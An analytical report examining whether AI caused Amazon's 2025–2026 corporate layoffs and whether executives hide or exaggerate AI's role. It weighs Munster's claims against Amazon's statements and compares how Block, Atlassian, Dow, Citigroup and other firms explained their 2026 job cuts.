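# Executives' reluctance to discuss AI job cuts after Amodei's Davos warning

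## What Munster and Amodei said in January 2026

Amazon, Microsoft and other large employers cut tens of thousands of office jobs in 2025 and early 2026, while bringing artificial intelligence (AI) into everyday office work. Investors, economists and the companies themselves disagree about how far AI explains the cuts and how candid executives have been. Some critics accuse executives of hiding AI's part in layoffs, while others accuse them of blaming AI for layoffs it didn't cause.

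On 20 January 2026, Dario Amodei warned at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, Switzerland, that AI could bring fast economic growth together with 10% unemployment. Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. On 23 January, the technology investor Gene Munster cited the warning, along with layoffs at Amazon, in a short post on X. He argued that AI's effect on the workforce is "hard to talk about" for the people who run companies.

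### Amodei's warning

Amodei made his remarks in a Wall Street Journal interview before an audience. The interviewer asked whether businesses and governments were doing enough to prepare for AI, and Amodei said no. According to the transcript Chiang published in *Read With Me*, Amodei began by saying that opinion about AI swings every few months between excitement and talk of a bubble, but the ability of the models has risen along a smooth exponential curve, much as computing power did under Moore's law.

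Amodei used programming as his example of where advances in AI lead. Some engineering leads at Anthropic had told him that they no longer wrote code themselves but edited what the company's model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote. Anthropic had built a new product, Claude Cowork, in about a week and a half, almost entirely with that model. Amodei said that an engineer who does only the last 10% of the work still has a job, but that this would not last forever. As the models do more of the work, software becomes cheap and output grows, but careers built over decades may disappear. He expected more jobs in the physical world, where robots are advancing more slowly, and fewer in office work.

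In the past, growth meant "lots of jobs for everyone", but Amodei thinks AI is disruptive enough to break that link, so a boom could come with joblessness. His evidence was weak for so large a conclusion. It came from one company, which sells AI, and the engineers he described were still employed.

Amodei described 10% unemployment as a possibility, more tentatively than the headlines suggested. He said that growth of 5% or 10% alongside 10% unemployment was "not logically inconsistent" and had just never happened before. He gave no date for it. The nearest he came to a timetable was predicting that within a year or two everyone would accept the need for government to share out the gains. The Journal's own article kept this caution, judging by the extract in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Says Government Should Help Ensure AI's Economic Upside Is Shared* (2026), where Amodei says only that there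 "could be" such a future.

He had been more specific in May 2025, when he said in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years, or between mid-2026 and mid-2030. He also described a scenario in which the economy grows 10% a year and 20% of people are out of work. The Davos figure is the low end of his earlier unemployment range, without a deadline.

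It would be a mistake to read this as a retreat. At another Davos session that week Amodei stood by his forecast for entry-level jobs, with the same window of one to five years, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind and Anthropic CEOs expect AI to hit entry-level jobs and internships* (2026). Fortune (2026) found the forecast again in an essay he published days later. But losing half of one class of jobs is a different event from a national unemployment rate of 10%, and only the May interview put a date on the second. (In July 2026 Anthropic's own head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued that AI had so far caused no material rise in US unemployment, as Fortune (2026) reported.)

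### Munster's post

Munster is a co-founder and managing partner of Deepwater Asset Management, an investment firm in Minneapolis. According to his Deepwater biography, he spent 21 years at the investment bank Piper Jaffray, covering Apple, Amazon, Google and Facebook as a senior analyst. Deepwater backs young technology companies and runs funds that hold listed ones, and says it manages or advises on more than $625 million. In *Gene Munster-Led Firm Announces a Range of New Funds*, it gave its mission as "Profit from where the world is going." Such a firm benefits if AI is changing how companies operate, so its partners have good reason to look for signs that it is.

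In his post, Munster (2026) argues that AI's impact on the workforce is hard to talk about. He quotes Amodei on the lack of awareness of what is coming and adds that unemployment could hit 10%. Amodei said both things at separate points in the interview, but he paired unemployment with growth, which Munster leaves out. Munster then writes that Amazon had that day outlined "its second phase of 30k job cuts, or 9% of corporate". He recalls that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, had called the earlier cuts "not even really AI driven" and put them down to culture.

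In his last three sentences, Munster argues that Jassy's response reveals a truth about AI and the workforce: "the reality is AI is the primary driver of a leaner organization." He writes that senior executives find it difficult to say this openly because such statements could affect the mindset of the employees who remain.

He offers no data for any of this. The post includes no count of tasks that Amazon has automated, no internal document and no account from a manager. Amodei's warning is about a future economy and doesn't explain why Amazon cut jobs in 2025. It is also unclear whether "a leaner organization" means Amazon or companies in general. The wider reading is more interesting but harder to support with evidence from a single company.

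### Two rounds of cuts, 30,000 jobs in all

Munster's sentence about the news contains two slips. Amazon had not yet outlined anything, and he was writing a day after the press report, Reuters' *Exclusive-Amazon plans thousands more corporate job cuts next week, sources say* (2026). That report relied on two unnamed people, and Amazon declined to comment on it. Bloomberg's *Amazon Gears Up to Ax Thousands More Corporate Employees* (2026) had a similar story the same day as Reuters, also from unnamed people. Amazon (2026) confirmed the cuts on 28 January, five days after Munster's post, telling staff that it was cutting approximately 16,000 roles.

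In its October message to staff, Amazon announced about 14,000 job cuts and hinted that it would find more places to "remove layers" in 2026. The company did not announce the figure of 30,000, which came from Reuters' unnamed sources, who described it as the target for the whole programme.

The 30,000 figure is the sum of two rounds, 14,000 in October 2025 and 16,000 in January 2026. Munster's wording could mean that, but it could also mean a second phase of 30,000 on top of the first, and some of the coverage took it that way. The Pakistani business outlet Profit headlined the agency's story *Amazon plans 30,000 more corporate job cuts next week, sources say* (2026), though the text gave 30,000 as the overall goal. When the January cuts became official, *Amazon cuts more corporate jobs in post-pandemic downsize* (Hallam, 2026) correctly described them as completing the move that began in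 October. According to Bloomberg's sources, there were two rounds because Amazon had let managers choose between cutting in October and waiting for the new year.

The "9% of corporate" figure is a share of Amazon's office staff, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) put at roughly 350,000 people. Cutting 30,000 jobs would remove 8.6% of them, and the January round alone comes to 4.6%. If there had been 30,000 further cuts, the two rounds would have totalled 44,000, or 12.6% of the office staff. The 30,000 jobs are about 1.9% of Amazon's 1.58 million employees, most of whom work in warehouses.

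### Three claims and how to test them

With the numbers straightened out, Munster's post comes down to three claims:

1. AI is the main reason companies are becoming leaner.
2. Executives avoid saying so.
3. They avoid it in order to protect the morale of the staff who stay.

The claims depend on one another, since executives can conceal AI's role in layoffs only if it had one, and they need a motive only if they are concealing it. Munster, however, reasons in the opposite direction, treating Jassy's denial as a sign that AI was the cause. Suppose AI caused five of ten rounds of layoffs. The five executives whose cuts had other causes truthfully deny that AI was the reason, and three of the other five deny it falsely. AI then caused three of the eight cuts where executives denied its role, which is a lower share than the five in ten overall. A denial could be evidence that AI was the cause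 only if concealment were common and a great many executives also claimed AI as a reason when it was not. Otherwise, Jassy's remark is weak evidence against Munster, and the case for AI as the cause has to rest on something other than executives' denials.

An **AI-attributed cut** is a job cut for which the employer publicly gives AI as a reason, whether or not AI caused it. An **AI-caused cut** is one that would not have happened without AI, whatever the employer says. Anyone can count AI-attributed cuts from press releases, but identifying AI-caused cuts requires knowing what the same company would have done that year without AI, which nobody can observe.

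AI can lead to job cuts in three ways. The most familiar is that software does the work. Amodei's engineers illustrate the early stage of this, though it need not end in layoffs. Bill McDermott, who runs the software company ServiceNow, told Shontell (*CEOs at Davos were split*, 2026) that AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) had taken over work in his IT department and that he had moved the people into other roles or put them in charge of the agents.

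Managers may also cut jobs because they expect AI to do the work later. Such an **anticipatory cut** can happen before any software is ready. Fortune (2025) reported that Jassy told employees in June 2025 that he expected AI to shrink Amazon's office workforce "in the next few years", and Axios described 1,500 corporate job cuts at Walmart as made in anticipation of the shift ahead. If the expectation proves wrong, the company may have to hire again, but AI still caused the original cut.

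AI can also lead to layoffs because data centres and chips are expensive, and a company may shrink its payroll to pay for them. A commentator at TheStreet Pro called Oracle the "poster child" of this trend, since it was weighing 20,000 to 30,000 layoffs while its AI build-out was projected to make its cash flow negative for several years. Michigan Public's *Amazon lays off thousands of corporate workers as it spends big* (2025) reported Amazon's October cuts alongside similar spending. In such cases AI does not take over anyone's tasks, so an executive could say in good faith that the cuts were not "AI-driven", even though the jobs would have survived if the company had spent less on AI.

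Munster's word "primary" sets a stricter standard than any of these routes. Suppose a company hired too many people during the pandemic and would have kept them if AI hadn't made it easier to manage without them. Overhiring and AI were both necessary for the cut, so it counts as AI-caused, but it is far from obvious that AI was the main driver. Amazon's case is similar. The first report of its plan, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), gave the reasons as cutting expenses and making up for pandemic overhiring.

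Good evidence that AI was the main cause would be cuts to tasks AI can do, at companies that already had the tools working and then maintained their output without refilling the posts. Labour statistics would also show employment in the most exposed occupations falling relative to otherwise similar ones. Equal cuts at companies that use little AI would count against the claim, as would layoffs that closely matched earlier hiring sprees. The absence of layoffs proves little either way, because companies can also reduce staff by leaving vacancies unfilled, which counts of job cuts don't include.

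The claim that executives were keeping quiet about AI job cuts was already circulating when Munster made it. In May 2025, Axios wrote that chief executives were "afraid to talk about it", based on private conversations with scores of them. Evidence that executives tell the public one thing and say another in private, or where a false statement carries a penalty, would support the claim. Shontell's account of Davos, published the same day as Munster's post, hints slightly at such a difference, because the Big Tech executive who flatly called AI a human "substitute" did so anonymously. But two of the optimists in the article are anonymous too. Executives who volunteer AI as a reason for job cuts are evidence against the claim. In February 2026, Jack Dorsey explicitly credited AI when his payments company Block cut about 4,000 people.

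Dorsey's frankness drew the opposite suspicion, and Mitchell (2026), in *Is AI the Strategy—or the Scapegoat—Behind Block's 40% Layoff?*, reported questions about whether AI was a cover story. Blaming AI for job cuts made for other reasons is usually called **AI washing**, a term that also covers false claims about AI products. The suspicion has some support. Fortune (2026) cited a January report from the consultancy Oxford Economics, which found that many layoffs that chief executives linked to AI in fact resulted from past overhiring.

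| | AI caused the cut | AI did not cause the cut |
|---|---|---|
| **Employer names AI** | Accurate attribution | AI washing |
| **Employer does not name AI** | The concealment Munster alleges | Accurate explanation |

Concealment and AI washing can both be common, in different companies or in the same company at different times. Concealment makes the count of job cuts attributed to AI too low and AI washing makes it too high, so the count alone doesn't show which is more common.

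Munster's claim about morale is the hardest of his claims to test, because it concerns what executives were thinking. If staff who survive a layoff take it worse when the employer names AI, then executives have the reason Munster describes. But fear of politicians, customers or lawsuits could also keep them silent. Internal messages would help identify the motive, and so would a consistent difference between what companies tell staff and what they tell investors. Amazon fits Munster's claim poorly on the second test, because Jassy played down AI to financial analysts on an earnings call, while the company's October message to employees had brought it up.

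## Amazon's explanations from June 2025 to January 2026

Amazon explained its job cuts several times and in different ways, though Munster built his case on a single remark by Andy Jassy. On 17 June 2025, Jassy told employees how he expected AI to affect their jobs. Beth Galetti, the senior vice president in charge of human resources, announced the first round of cuts in a message that Amazon published on 28 October. Two days later, Jassy took a question about the cuts on a call with financial analysts, and Amazon's *AMZN Earnings Call Transcript* (2025) gives his full answer. Galetti announced the second round in another message, published on 28 January 2026.

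| Text | Audience | Reason for a smaller staff | References to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jassy's memo, 17 June 2025 | Employees, and the public through Amazon's website | Efficiency gains from AI | A forecast that AI will shrink the corporate workforce "in the next few years" |
| Galetti's message, 28 October 2025 | Employees and the public | Too many layers, too much bureaucracy, money needed for "our biggest bets" | AI lets companies innovate faster, so Amazon has to be leaner |
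| Jassy's earnings call, 30 October 2025 | Financial analysts and investors | Culture, after years of growth had added people and layers | The cuts are "not even really AI-driven, not right now, at least" |
| Galetti's message, 28 January 2026 | Employees and the public | Too many layers, too much bureaucracy | None |

### The June memo and the October message

Most of Jassy's memo is about products, and his forecast about jobs takes up three sentences near the end. He wrote that some existing jobs would need fewer people and other kinds of work would need more. He said the net effect was hard to know, but predicted that the corporate workforce would shrink because AI agents would take over tasks.

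By Jassy's account, most of this was still to come. Amazon had built or started on more than 1,000 generative AI services and applications, which he called a small fraction of what it would eventually build, and many of the agents he described did not exist yet. The first round of cuts, affecting 14,000 people, came four months later. It is hard to believe that agents had taken over all their work by then, though Amazon could have built a good deal in that time.

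Jassy linked AI to Amazon's culture from the start. In the memo, he also said he wanted the company to operate like "the world's largest start-up", lean and fast, and called AI "a substantial catalyst" for that. Munster, by contrast, treats culture as the excuse and AI as the real reason.

Jassy repeated the forecast in an interview with Jim Cramer of CNBC, which Fortune (2025) covered on 1 July. He was softer on the second-quarter earnings call at the end of the month. Lichtenberg (2025) noticed "a different tone" as Jassy dwelt on how AI was changing the way Amazon wrote code, ran its finances and served customers.

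In October, Galetti presented the cuts as the next step in a campaign against layers and bureaucracy that Jassy had begun with a note to staff in 2024. She mentioned AI only to explain why a company that was doing well needed to cut jobs, a question she expected from employees. She said AI allows companies to innovate much faster than before, so Amazon needed fewer layers to keep up.

In June, Jassy had predicted that AI would do some of the work, whereas Galetti argued that AI was speeding up competition and that a large hierarchy was too slow for it. Her argument adds another way AI could lead to job cuts, besides software doing the work, managers expecting it to, and the cost of data centres. If she meant it, AI may have caused some of the cuts in the sense used here, because without AI Amazon would have been under less pressure to speed up. But Amazon's campaign to remove management layers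 was already a year old, so it might have made many of the same cuts anyway.

Much of the press simplified Galetti's message. The headline of *Amazon Confirms 14,000 Layoffs*, in the trade magazine CRN, gave AI innovation as the reason. NBC News' *Tens of thousands of layoffs are being blamed on AI* reported that Amazon had called AI "a leading cause", which goes beyond what Galetti wrote. A few hours after her message, a second Amazon representative, who would not give her name, told NBC News that AI was "not the reason behind the vast majority of reductions". Jassy also played down AI's role two days later.

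### "Not right now, at least"

On the October call, Mark Mahaney, an analyst at the investment bank Evercore ISI, asked whether Amazon was getting enough efficiency from AI to keep its headcount roughly flat for the foreseeable future. Jassy replied that the announcement was "not really financially driven" and "not even really AI-driven, not right now, at least", and said the reason was culture.

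Munster quoted the remark without its last five words. The shortened version sounds like a denial that AI has anything to do with staffing at Amazon. The full remark covers only one round of cuts at one moment and leaves open the possibility that AI will drive later ones, which fits the June memo. Jassy had raised the subject with the entire staff himself, so it is hard to accuse him of avoiding it.

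The missing words support Munster's view in one respect. "AI-driven" is a loose term, and Jassy may have meant only that software was not yet doing the work of the people who were leaving. He could have said that AI was not the driver "right now" even if managers had cut those jobs because they expected agents to take over in 2026. He also never answered Mahaney's question, which was about the future.

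Jassy used "culture" to refer to Amazon's structure, but some coverage misread him. In Fortune, *CEO Andy Jassy says Amazon's 14,000 layoffs weren't about cutting costs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) took the word to mean that the dismissed employees were a poor cultural fit. Jassy said that a company that grows quickly for several years ends up with many more people and layers, and that the employees who do the actual work lose the freedom to make quick decisions. He also said that the "technology transformation happening right now" made it important to be lean, flat and fast. This is close to Galetti's argument, though Jassy did not use the word AI.

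Jassy had a commercial reason to attribute the layoffs to AI. Earlier on the same call, he told analysts that customers had used Transform, one of Amazon's AI agents, to save 700,000 hours of manual work, or 335 years of a developer's time. Amazon sells such tools and would benefit from presenting itself as proof that they work. Ernie Tedeschi, a former chief economist of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, said in Axios' *Amazon CEO says layoffs aren't about AI* (2025) that companies were under heavy pressure to tell investors they were adopting AI. Since Jassy passed up an easy chance to do so, he either believed what he said or had a stronger reason to play down AI.

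### The message that left AI out

In January, Galetti said the second round of cuts was needed because some teams had not finished reorganising in October. She again wrote about layers, ownership and bureaucracy, and came closest to mentioning AI when she referred to "a world that's changing faster than ever". She dropped her earlier explanation of why a successful company was cutting jobs and instead addressed the worry that Amazon would now announce broad cuts every few months. "That's not our plan," she wrote. Staff had reason to be nervous. The German broadcaster DW reported that Amazon had just mistakenly sent some of its cloud employees an email that appeared to call the layoffs "Project Dawn".

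When asked about AI, Amazon returned to its October wording. The Daily Herald's *Some companies tie AI to layoffs, but the reality is more complicated* quotes an emailed statement in which the company said AI was "not the reason behind the vast majority of these reductions". This is more specific than anything Jassy or Galetti said, and it allows that AI was the reason for a minority of the cuts. Amazon did not say how many. The phrase "the vast majority" is vague, but if it means at least nine in ten, AI could account for as many as 3,000 of the 30,000 jobs, still far too few to make it the primary driver.

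Of the four texts, the January message most supports Munster's idea that executives keep quiet to protect morale. Galetti was writing to the people who would stay, and she left out a reason she had given them three months earlier. But the June memo, the bluntest of the four, also went to employees, so any effort to protect morale must have begun later. Jassy was more reassuring with investors on both earnings calls. The comparison between audiences is rough, because Amazon put all three staff messages on its public website, where investors could read them the same day.

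Gallego (2025), a US senator from Arizona, wrote to Amazon on 1 December asking about the "basis and impact" of the cuts, so that he could consider action in Congress. He noted that the company had urged workers to learn about AI without firmly committing to retrain them. Under such scrutiny, Amazon might have stopped mentioning AI on its lawyers' advice. Galetti might also have dropped the point because reporters had made too much of it in October, or because AI had little to do with the January cuts. The published texts show that Amazon's account of AI changed, but they fit all of these explanations equally well. Drafts, internal emails or testimony from the people who wrote the messages could show why it changed.

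### Pandemic hiring

The first explanation Reuters' sources gave for the cuts was pandemic hiring. Amazon's workforce doubled during the pandemic, according to Chapman (2025) in *Amazon is pushing out thousands of workers into a job market*, and Axios reported that it had around 1.6 million workers after that growth. It had 1.56 million at the time of the October cuts.

These totals are of limited help because they consist mostly of warehouse workers, and the cuts fell on office staff. Showing that Amazon had hired too many office workers would require knowing how many it had before the pandemic, and neither Jassy nor Galetti gave that figure.

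The timing also makes the cuts harder to explain by overhiring. Amazon had already eliminated about 27,000 jobs in the round that TechRound dates to 2022, and the second round, three years later, was slightly larger. But Karan Girotra, a professor of management at Cornell University, told the Daily Herald that Amazon was still scaling back from a glut of hiring. Jassy similarly told Mahaney that the surplus of people and layers came from several years of rapid growth.

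If overhiring were the main cause, the deepest cuts should have come in the departments that grew fastest between 2020 and 2022. Amazon did not publish the numbers needed to check this, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that in January the company did not say which business units would lose jobs.

That winter, Amazon cut about 5,000 retail jobs, clearly because it had decided to close almost all of its Amazon Go and Amazon Fresh shops. These cuts were separate from the 16,000 in its offices.

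### Layers of management

The complaint about management layers is older than the talk of AI taking jobs. Jassy's note on culture appeared in 2024, the year before he predicted a smaller workforce, and his cost-cutting began even earlier. Del Rey (2025), who covers Amazon for Fortune, wrote that Jeff Bezos had handed Jassy a "bloated and sometimes wasteful company" nearly four years earlier. The campaign against bureaucracy seems unlikely to be a cover story invented for the layoffs, because it began so long before them.

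Removing layers doesn't account for everyone who left, though. The October cuts included senior program managers, but also software engineers, applied scientists and principal designers, according to CRN Asia's *Amazon confirms 16,000 layoffs to remove ‘bureaucracy’*. Those are mostly people who make things, and cutting an engineer who manages nobody doesn't remove a layer. The list doesn't show how many people in each job were cut, and some engineers do lead teams. Still, if managers had been the main target, Amazon could easily have said how many of the 30,000 were managers, and neither of Galetti's messages includes that number.

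Removing layers and adopting AI can also be overlapping explanations. Girotra thought it possible that companies were cutting middle managers because AI had made staff more productive, though he doubted that decision-makers cared much about the reason, saying they "just need to cut costs and make it happen". Software that writes status reports or tracks projects could let one manager supervise more people. An executive might then truthfully describe a cut as removing layers even though AI had made it possible.

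### Paying for data centres

The remaining alternative explanation for the job cuts is financial. Amazon's capital spending, mostly on AI, was $128 billion in 2025. In February 2026 the company announced a plan to spend $200 billion that year, and in July it raised the figure to $220 billion, according to *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). Jassy attributed the increase mainly to the price of memory chips.

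Verdict argued in 2025 that AI was behind Amazon's layoffs because of the company's spending on it. Amazon's profits did not cover the investment it needed, Verdict said, so it had to keep borrowing, and lenders want to see healthy finances. Galetti gave this argument some support in October when she wrote of "shifting resources" to the company's biggest bets. Jassy contradicted it two days later when he said the cuts were not really about money.

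The accounts for the third quarter, before and after a year of this spending, show the strain:

| | Third quarter 2025 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Operating income | $17.4 billion | $28.1 billion |
| Net income | $21.2 billion | $20.7 billion |
| Capital spending | $34.2 billion | $75.9 billion |
| Free cash flow over the previous 12 months | $14.8 billion | −$42.4 billion |

Free cash flow is the cash a company has left after running its business and buying buildings and equipment. Amazon's fell by about $57 billion in a year, mainly because of investment in AI, according to company results reported in Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026). It was still positive when Galetti announced the first cuts, but executives could see that it would come under pressure, since Brian Olsavsky, the finance chief, told analysts that week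 that spending would rise again in 2026.

Job cuts could do little to fund Amazon's data centres. If each of the 30,000 jobs cost Amazon $250,000 a year in pay, shares and benefits, eliminating them all would save $7.5 billion a year, about 8% of the $92 billion by which capital spending was due to rise between 2025 and 2026. The savings also took time to arrive. Amazon set aside $1.8 billion for severance in the quarter that ended on 30 September 2025, four weeks before the announcement, so planning was well advanced by then. The cuts may have reassured lenders and shareholders that the company was watching its costs. Jassy said on the October 2026 call that Amazon could afford the programme and would spend significantly more in 2027, according to the Chinese report *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026).

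Amazon's profits rule out financial distress as an explanation for the cuts. ABC News (2026) reported that profit rose 38% in the quarter before the October cuts. That figure overstates the company's performance because it includes a $9.5 billion pre-tax gain on Amazon's stake in Anthropic, Amodei's company, and the gain was larger than the entire increase. Operating income, which excludes such gains, was still $17.4 billion that quarter.

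A year later Amazon (2026) reported an operating margin of 13.9%, its highest ever. Most of the rise in operating income came from the growth of its cloud business and the end of one-off charges from 2025, rather than from the smaller staff or AI tools.

### The case for AI itself

Munster can be right about Amazon only if AI outweighed all of this. The strongest evidence for his view is that, within eight months of Jassy's forecast, Amazon cut 30,000 of the jobs the forecast concerned. Amazon was also pressing its staff hard to use AI tools. N. Lee Plumb, who lost his job there in January, told the Daily Herald that managers received reports on employees who did not use them.

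Plumb had been his team's head of "AI enablement" and said that only five people in the whole company used Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, more than he did. He was sceptical that AI explained the layoffs. A company might simply have been bloated, he said, and could cut staff, credit AI and give investors "a value story". That is a description of AI washing, and it fits Amazon poorly, since the company was by then denying that AI was the main reason. (Plumb was also running for Congress on a platform critical of the technology industry's hiring.)

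Girotra's objection is more substantial. When AI speeds up office work, most of the gain goes at first to individuals, who finish earlier. The employer can manage with fewer people only after it has reorganised the work around the tools, and he was not convinced that Amazon had done so. A stronger case for AI as the cause would need evidence from particular teams, such as a department that lost a fifth of its staff but handled the same volume of work because an AI agent did the rest. Amazon's messages included no such evidence. The growth in its staff and management layers explains the 30,000 cuts at least as well as AI does, and the company was complaining about layers before it predicted that AI would reduce its workforce.

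### Smaller cuts later in 2026

Amazon has made several small job cuts since January, but none on the scale of that month's. In July it eliminated an undisclosed number of jobs in its artificial general intelligence division, which builds large AI models. *Amazon Confirms AGI Layoffs Ahead Of Q2 Earnings Report* (Millward, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the company was "sharpening our focus" on the projects that mattered most to customers. Amazon did not suggest that AI had replaced these workers.

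The October cuts are more suggestive of AI replacing workers. Bishop (2026) reports in *Amazon confirms job cuts impacting hundreds of employees in retail unit* that Amazon laid off hundreds of people from teams including customer service, seller support and retail engineering. Jassy had told staff in June 2025 that Amazon had rebuilt its customer service chatbot with generative AI and that AI tools were helping sellers write their product pages, so these were likely places for software to replace office workers. But the overlap between the affected departments and the AI tools doesn't show that the chatbot was doing the work of the people who left.

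Later that month Amazon cut about 250 jobs in its devices and services unit. Free Press Journal's *How Many Employees Has Amazon Laid Off This Year?* (2026) counted roughly 17,250 disclosed job cuts so far that year, which is a minimum because Amazon publishes no running count. The January round made up more than nine-tenths of that total, so Galetti had so far kept her word about broad reductions.

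On 1 December Amazon cut fewer than 1,000 more corporate jobs, in its Kindle, books, Amazon Business and human resources teams (Betz, 2026, *Amazon cuts white-collar jobs across Kindle, books and HR units*). Jassy's memo had also raised the prospect of automation in human resources, since he planned new agents for the company's administrative departments. But the spokesman Brad Glasser said, without mentioning AI, that Amazon was always reviewing its "team structures" and had adjusted some of them so that it could move fast (KIRO 7, 2026, *Amazon lays off hundreds of corporate employees*).

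## How other companies explained their cuts

Amazon did not mention AI in its January 2026 message to staff, but Pinterest, Dow, Block and Atlassian all did when they announced job cuts between January and March. The head of Citigroup also mentioned it that winter in a memo to the whole bank. ASML, a Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, and the online marketplace eBay gave other reasons for their cuts in the same months.

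Companies that mention AI when they announce layoffs can mean quite different things by it:

| What the company said | Company and date (2026) | Jobs cut | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI lets a smaller team do the work | Block, 26 February | Over 4,000 (about 40%) | A smaller team with the tools "can do more and do it better" |
| The cuts help pay for AI | Atlassian, 11 March | About 1,600 (10%) | "self-fund further investment in AI and enterprise sales" |
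| The cuts help pay for AI | Pinterest, late January | Under 780 (less than 15%) | Resources will go to "AI-focused roles" |
| AI is one way among several to raise profits | Dow, 29 January | About 4,500 (13%) | "in part by utilizing AI and automation" |
| AI will make some jobs unnecessary over time | Citigroup, 14 January | About 1,000 (0.4%) | Some roles "will no longer be required" |
| The company is reorganising | ASML, late January | 1,700 | Changes made "at a moment of strength" |
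| The company is reorganising | eBay, 26 February | About 800 (6%) | "strategic priorities" |

### Block

Block runs the payment services Square and Cash App. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, opened Block's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter* by announcing that the company was shrinking from over 10,000 people to just under 6,000. "Intelligence tools have changed what it means to build and run a company," he wrote. He thought most companies were late to see this and would make similar changes within a year. He said weak results were not the reason for the cuts. Gross profit in the quarter was 24% higher than a year earlier, and Block expected 18% growth in 2026 with the smaller staff.

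No other company in the table said as plainly as Dorsey's that AI does people's work. But he was partly talking about the future. He said the smaller team would use "the tools we're building" and stressed how quickly such tools were improving, so some of the layoffs anticipated future improvements. He gave no figure for the work the tools had already taken over and named no team that had managed with fewer people.

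Block had reasons besides AI to shrink. It had been restructuring since 2024 while its share price lagged, and had already cut jobs in several smaller rounds, according to Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey's Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026). Former employees also disputed Dorsey's account. LeadDev's *The latest tech layoffs have all the hallmarks of AI washing* (2026) quotes one of them, from The Guardian, who distinguished between what AI can technically do and what a chief executive decides based on his own interpretation of it.

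At least four people said that Block had rehired them within weeks. That is one in a thousand of those who left, too few to show that Dorsey had misjudged the AI tools. Whether Block meets its profit forecast with 6,000 people will be a better test. But meeting it would show only that Block could manage without the other 4,000, which could be because it was overstaffed rather than because of AI.

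### Atlassian, Pinterest and Dow

Atlassian sells software that teams use to plan and track their work. In a letter to staff (Atlassian, 2026), its chief executive, Mike Cannon-Brookes, included a section headed "Is AI replacing these roles?" He answered that this was not the company's approach, but that it would be "disingenuous to pretend" AI made no difference to the skills it needed or to "the number of roles required in certain areas". He didn't say which areas or how many roles. The first reasons he gave for the cuts were to pay for AI and a larger sales force and to reach steady profits sooner.

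AI may also have pushed Atlassian towards the cuts by threatening its product, whether or not it could do anyone's job there. The Next Web's *Atlassian is cutting 1,600 jobs and replacing its CTO* noted investors' fear that AI agents could make conventional business software obsolete, and Cannon-Brookes wrote that the standard for software companies on growth and profit had risen. Bloomberg's *Atlassian to Reduce 1,600 Jobs in the Latest AI-Linked Cuts* (2026) also pointed to a slump across the industry since the pandemic.

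Pinterest said it would move resources to AI-focused roles and to "teams that drive AI adoption and execution", according to a US Securities and Exchange Commission filing quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Pinterest to Cut 'Less Than 15%' of Staff Amid AI Push*. It wanted different staff, and did not say that software would do the work of those who left. The company was more guarded about who was leaving, and fired two employees who had built a tool to track the layoffs (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

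In the University of Sydney's *Tech companies are blaming massive layoffs on AI* (2026), Uri Gal, a professor of business information systems, also distinguishes layoffs that AI makes possible from layoffs that pay for AI. Yet his article opens by listing Atlassian, Block and Amazon as companies that cut jobs because they rely more on AI, though only Block gave that reason.

Dow, the chemicals company, barely connected AI with its job losses. Its press release (Dow, 2026) lists AI and automation as part of a plan to raise yearly operating profit by at least $2 billion. The 4,500 job cuts appear further down, with a severance cost of $600 million to $800 million. The release also mentions simpler processes and a "prolonged trough" in the industry. On the same day, weak demand led Dow to forecast lower revenue than analysts had expected, according to Reuters' *Dow to cut 4,500 jobs, forecasts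 weak revenue amid sluggish demand* (2026). A long slump is reason enough for a chemicals company to cut staff, and the release doesn't show how many of the 4,500 jobs Dow would have kept without AI.

### Citigroup, ASML and eBay

Citigroup's explanations for its cuts varied. When it cut about 1,000 jobs in mid-January, a spokesperson said it was adjusting its "staffing levels, locations and expertise" to current business needs, according to VCPost's *Citigroup Trims Workforce Again as Bank Moves Toward 20,000 Job Reduction Goal* (2026). The statement did not mention AI. But in a memo the same week, chief executive Jane Fraser told more than 200,000 employees that automation, AI and simpler processes would change some jobs, create others and eliminate the rest. Finance chief Mark Mason told reporters more directly that he expected headcount to keep falling as the bank got more out of "tools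 like AI", according to InvestmentNews' *Jane Fraser tells Citi staff 'we are judged on our results'* (2026).

Citigroup's January cuts were part of its plan, announced in early 2024, to eliminate 20,000 jobs. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Citigroup CEO Jane Fraser warns of job cuts* that the plan was meant to remove management layers and save up to $2.5 billion. AI may have made the target easier to reach, but the bank set it before AI agents were widely used. Burleigh (2026) reported in *As AI wipes out desk jobs* that Fraser was having 175,000 employees trained in AI so that they could "reinvent themselves" before their roles changed.

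ASML is the clearest case of a company cutting jobs to become more efficient. It sells the machines that print circuits on the most advanced chips, so it was benefiting from the AI boom, and its sales had risen 16% in a year. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, said that it had too many layers and that "we want to make sure engineers can be engineers again" (Zillman, 2026, *'AI-washing' and 'forever layoffs'*). Jassy had made much the same argument at Amazon.

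eBay said only that it was aligning its workforce with its strategic priorities, according to QOSHE's *eBay layoffs today* (2026). That phrase tells a reader almost nothing, as Block showed on the same day. In its SEC filing, Block said that the cuts would align its structure with its operating model and strategic priorities, according to HODL FM (2026), and SiliconANGLE (2026) described the restructuring in similar terms. If Dorsey had published nothing but the filing, Block would have looked just like eBay. Companies use such language whether AI matters to a cut or not.

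### Whether these statements refute Munster

Munster wrote that executives find it hard to say openly that AI is making their companies leaner. As a statement about executives in general, this was wrong when he made it, because Fraser and Mason had spoken about it nine days earlier. Dorsey later showed that it was possible too, by saying it to shareholders and posting his note to staff on X. Munster could not have known about Block, Atlassian, Dow or Pinterest, which all made their announcements after his post.

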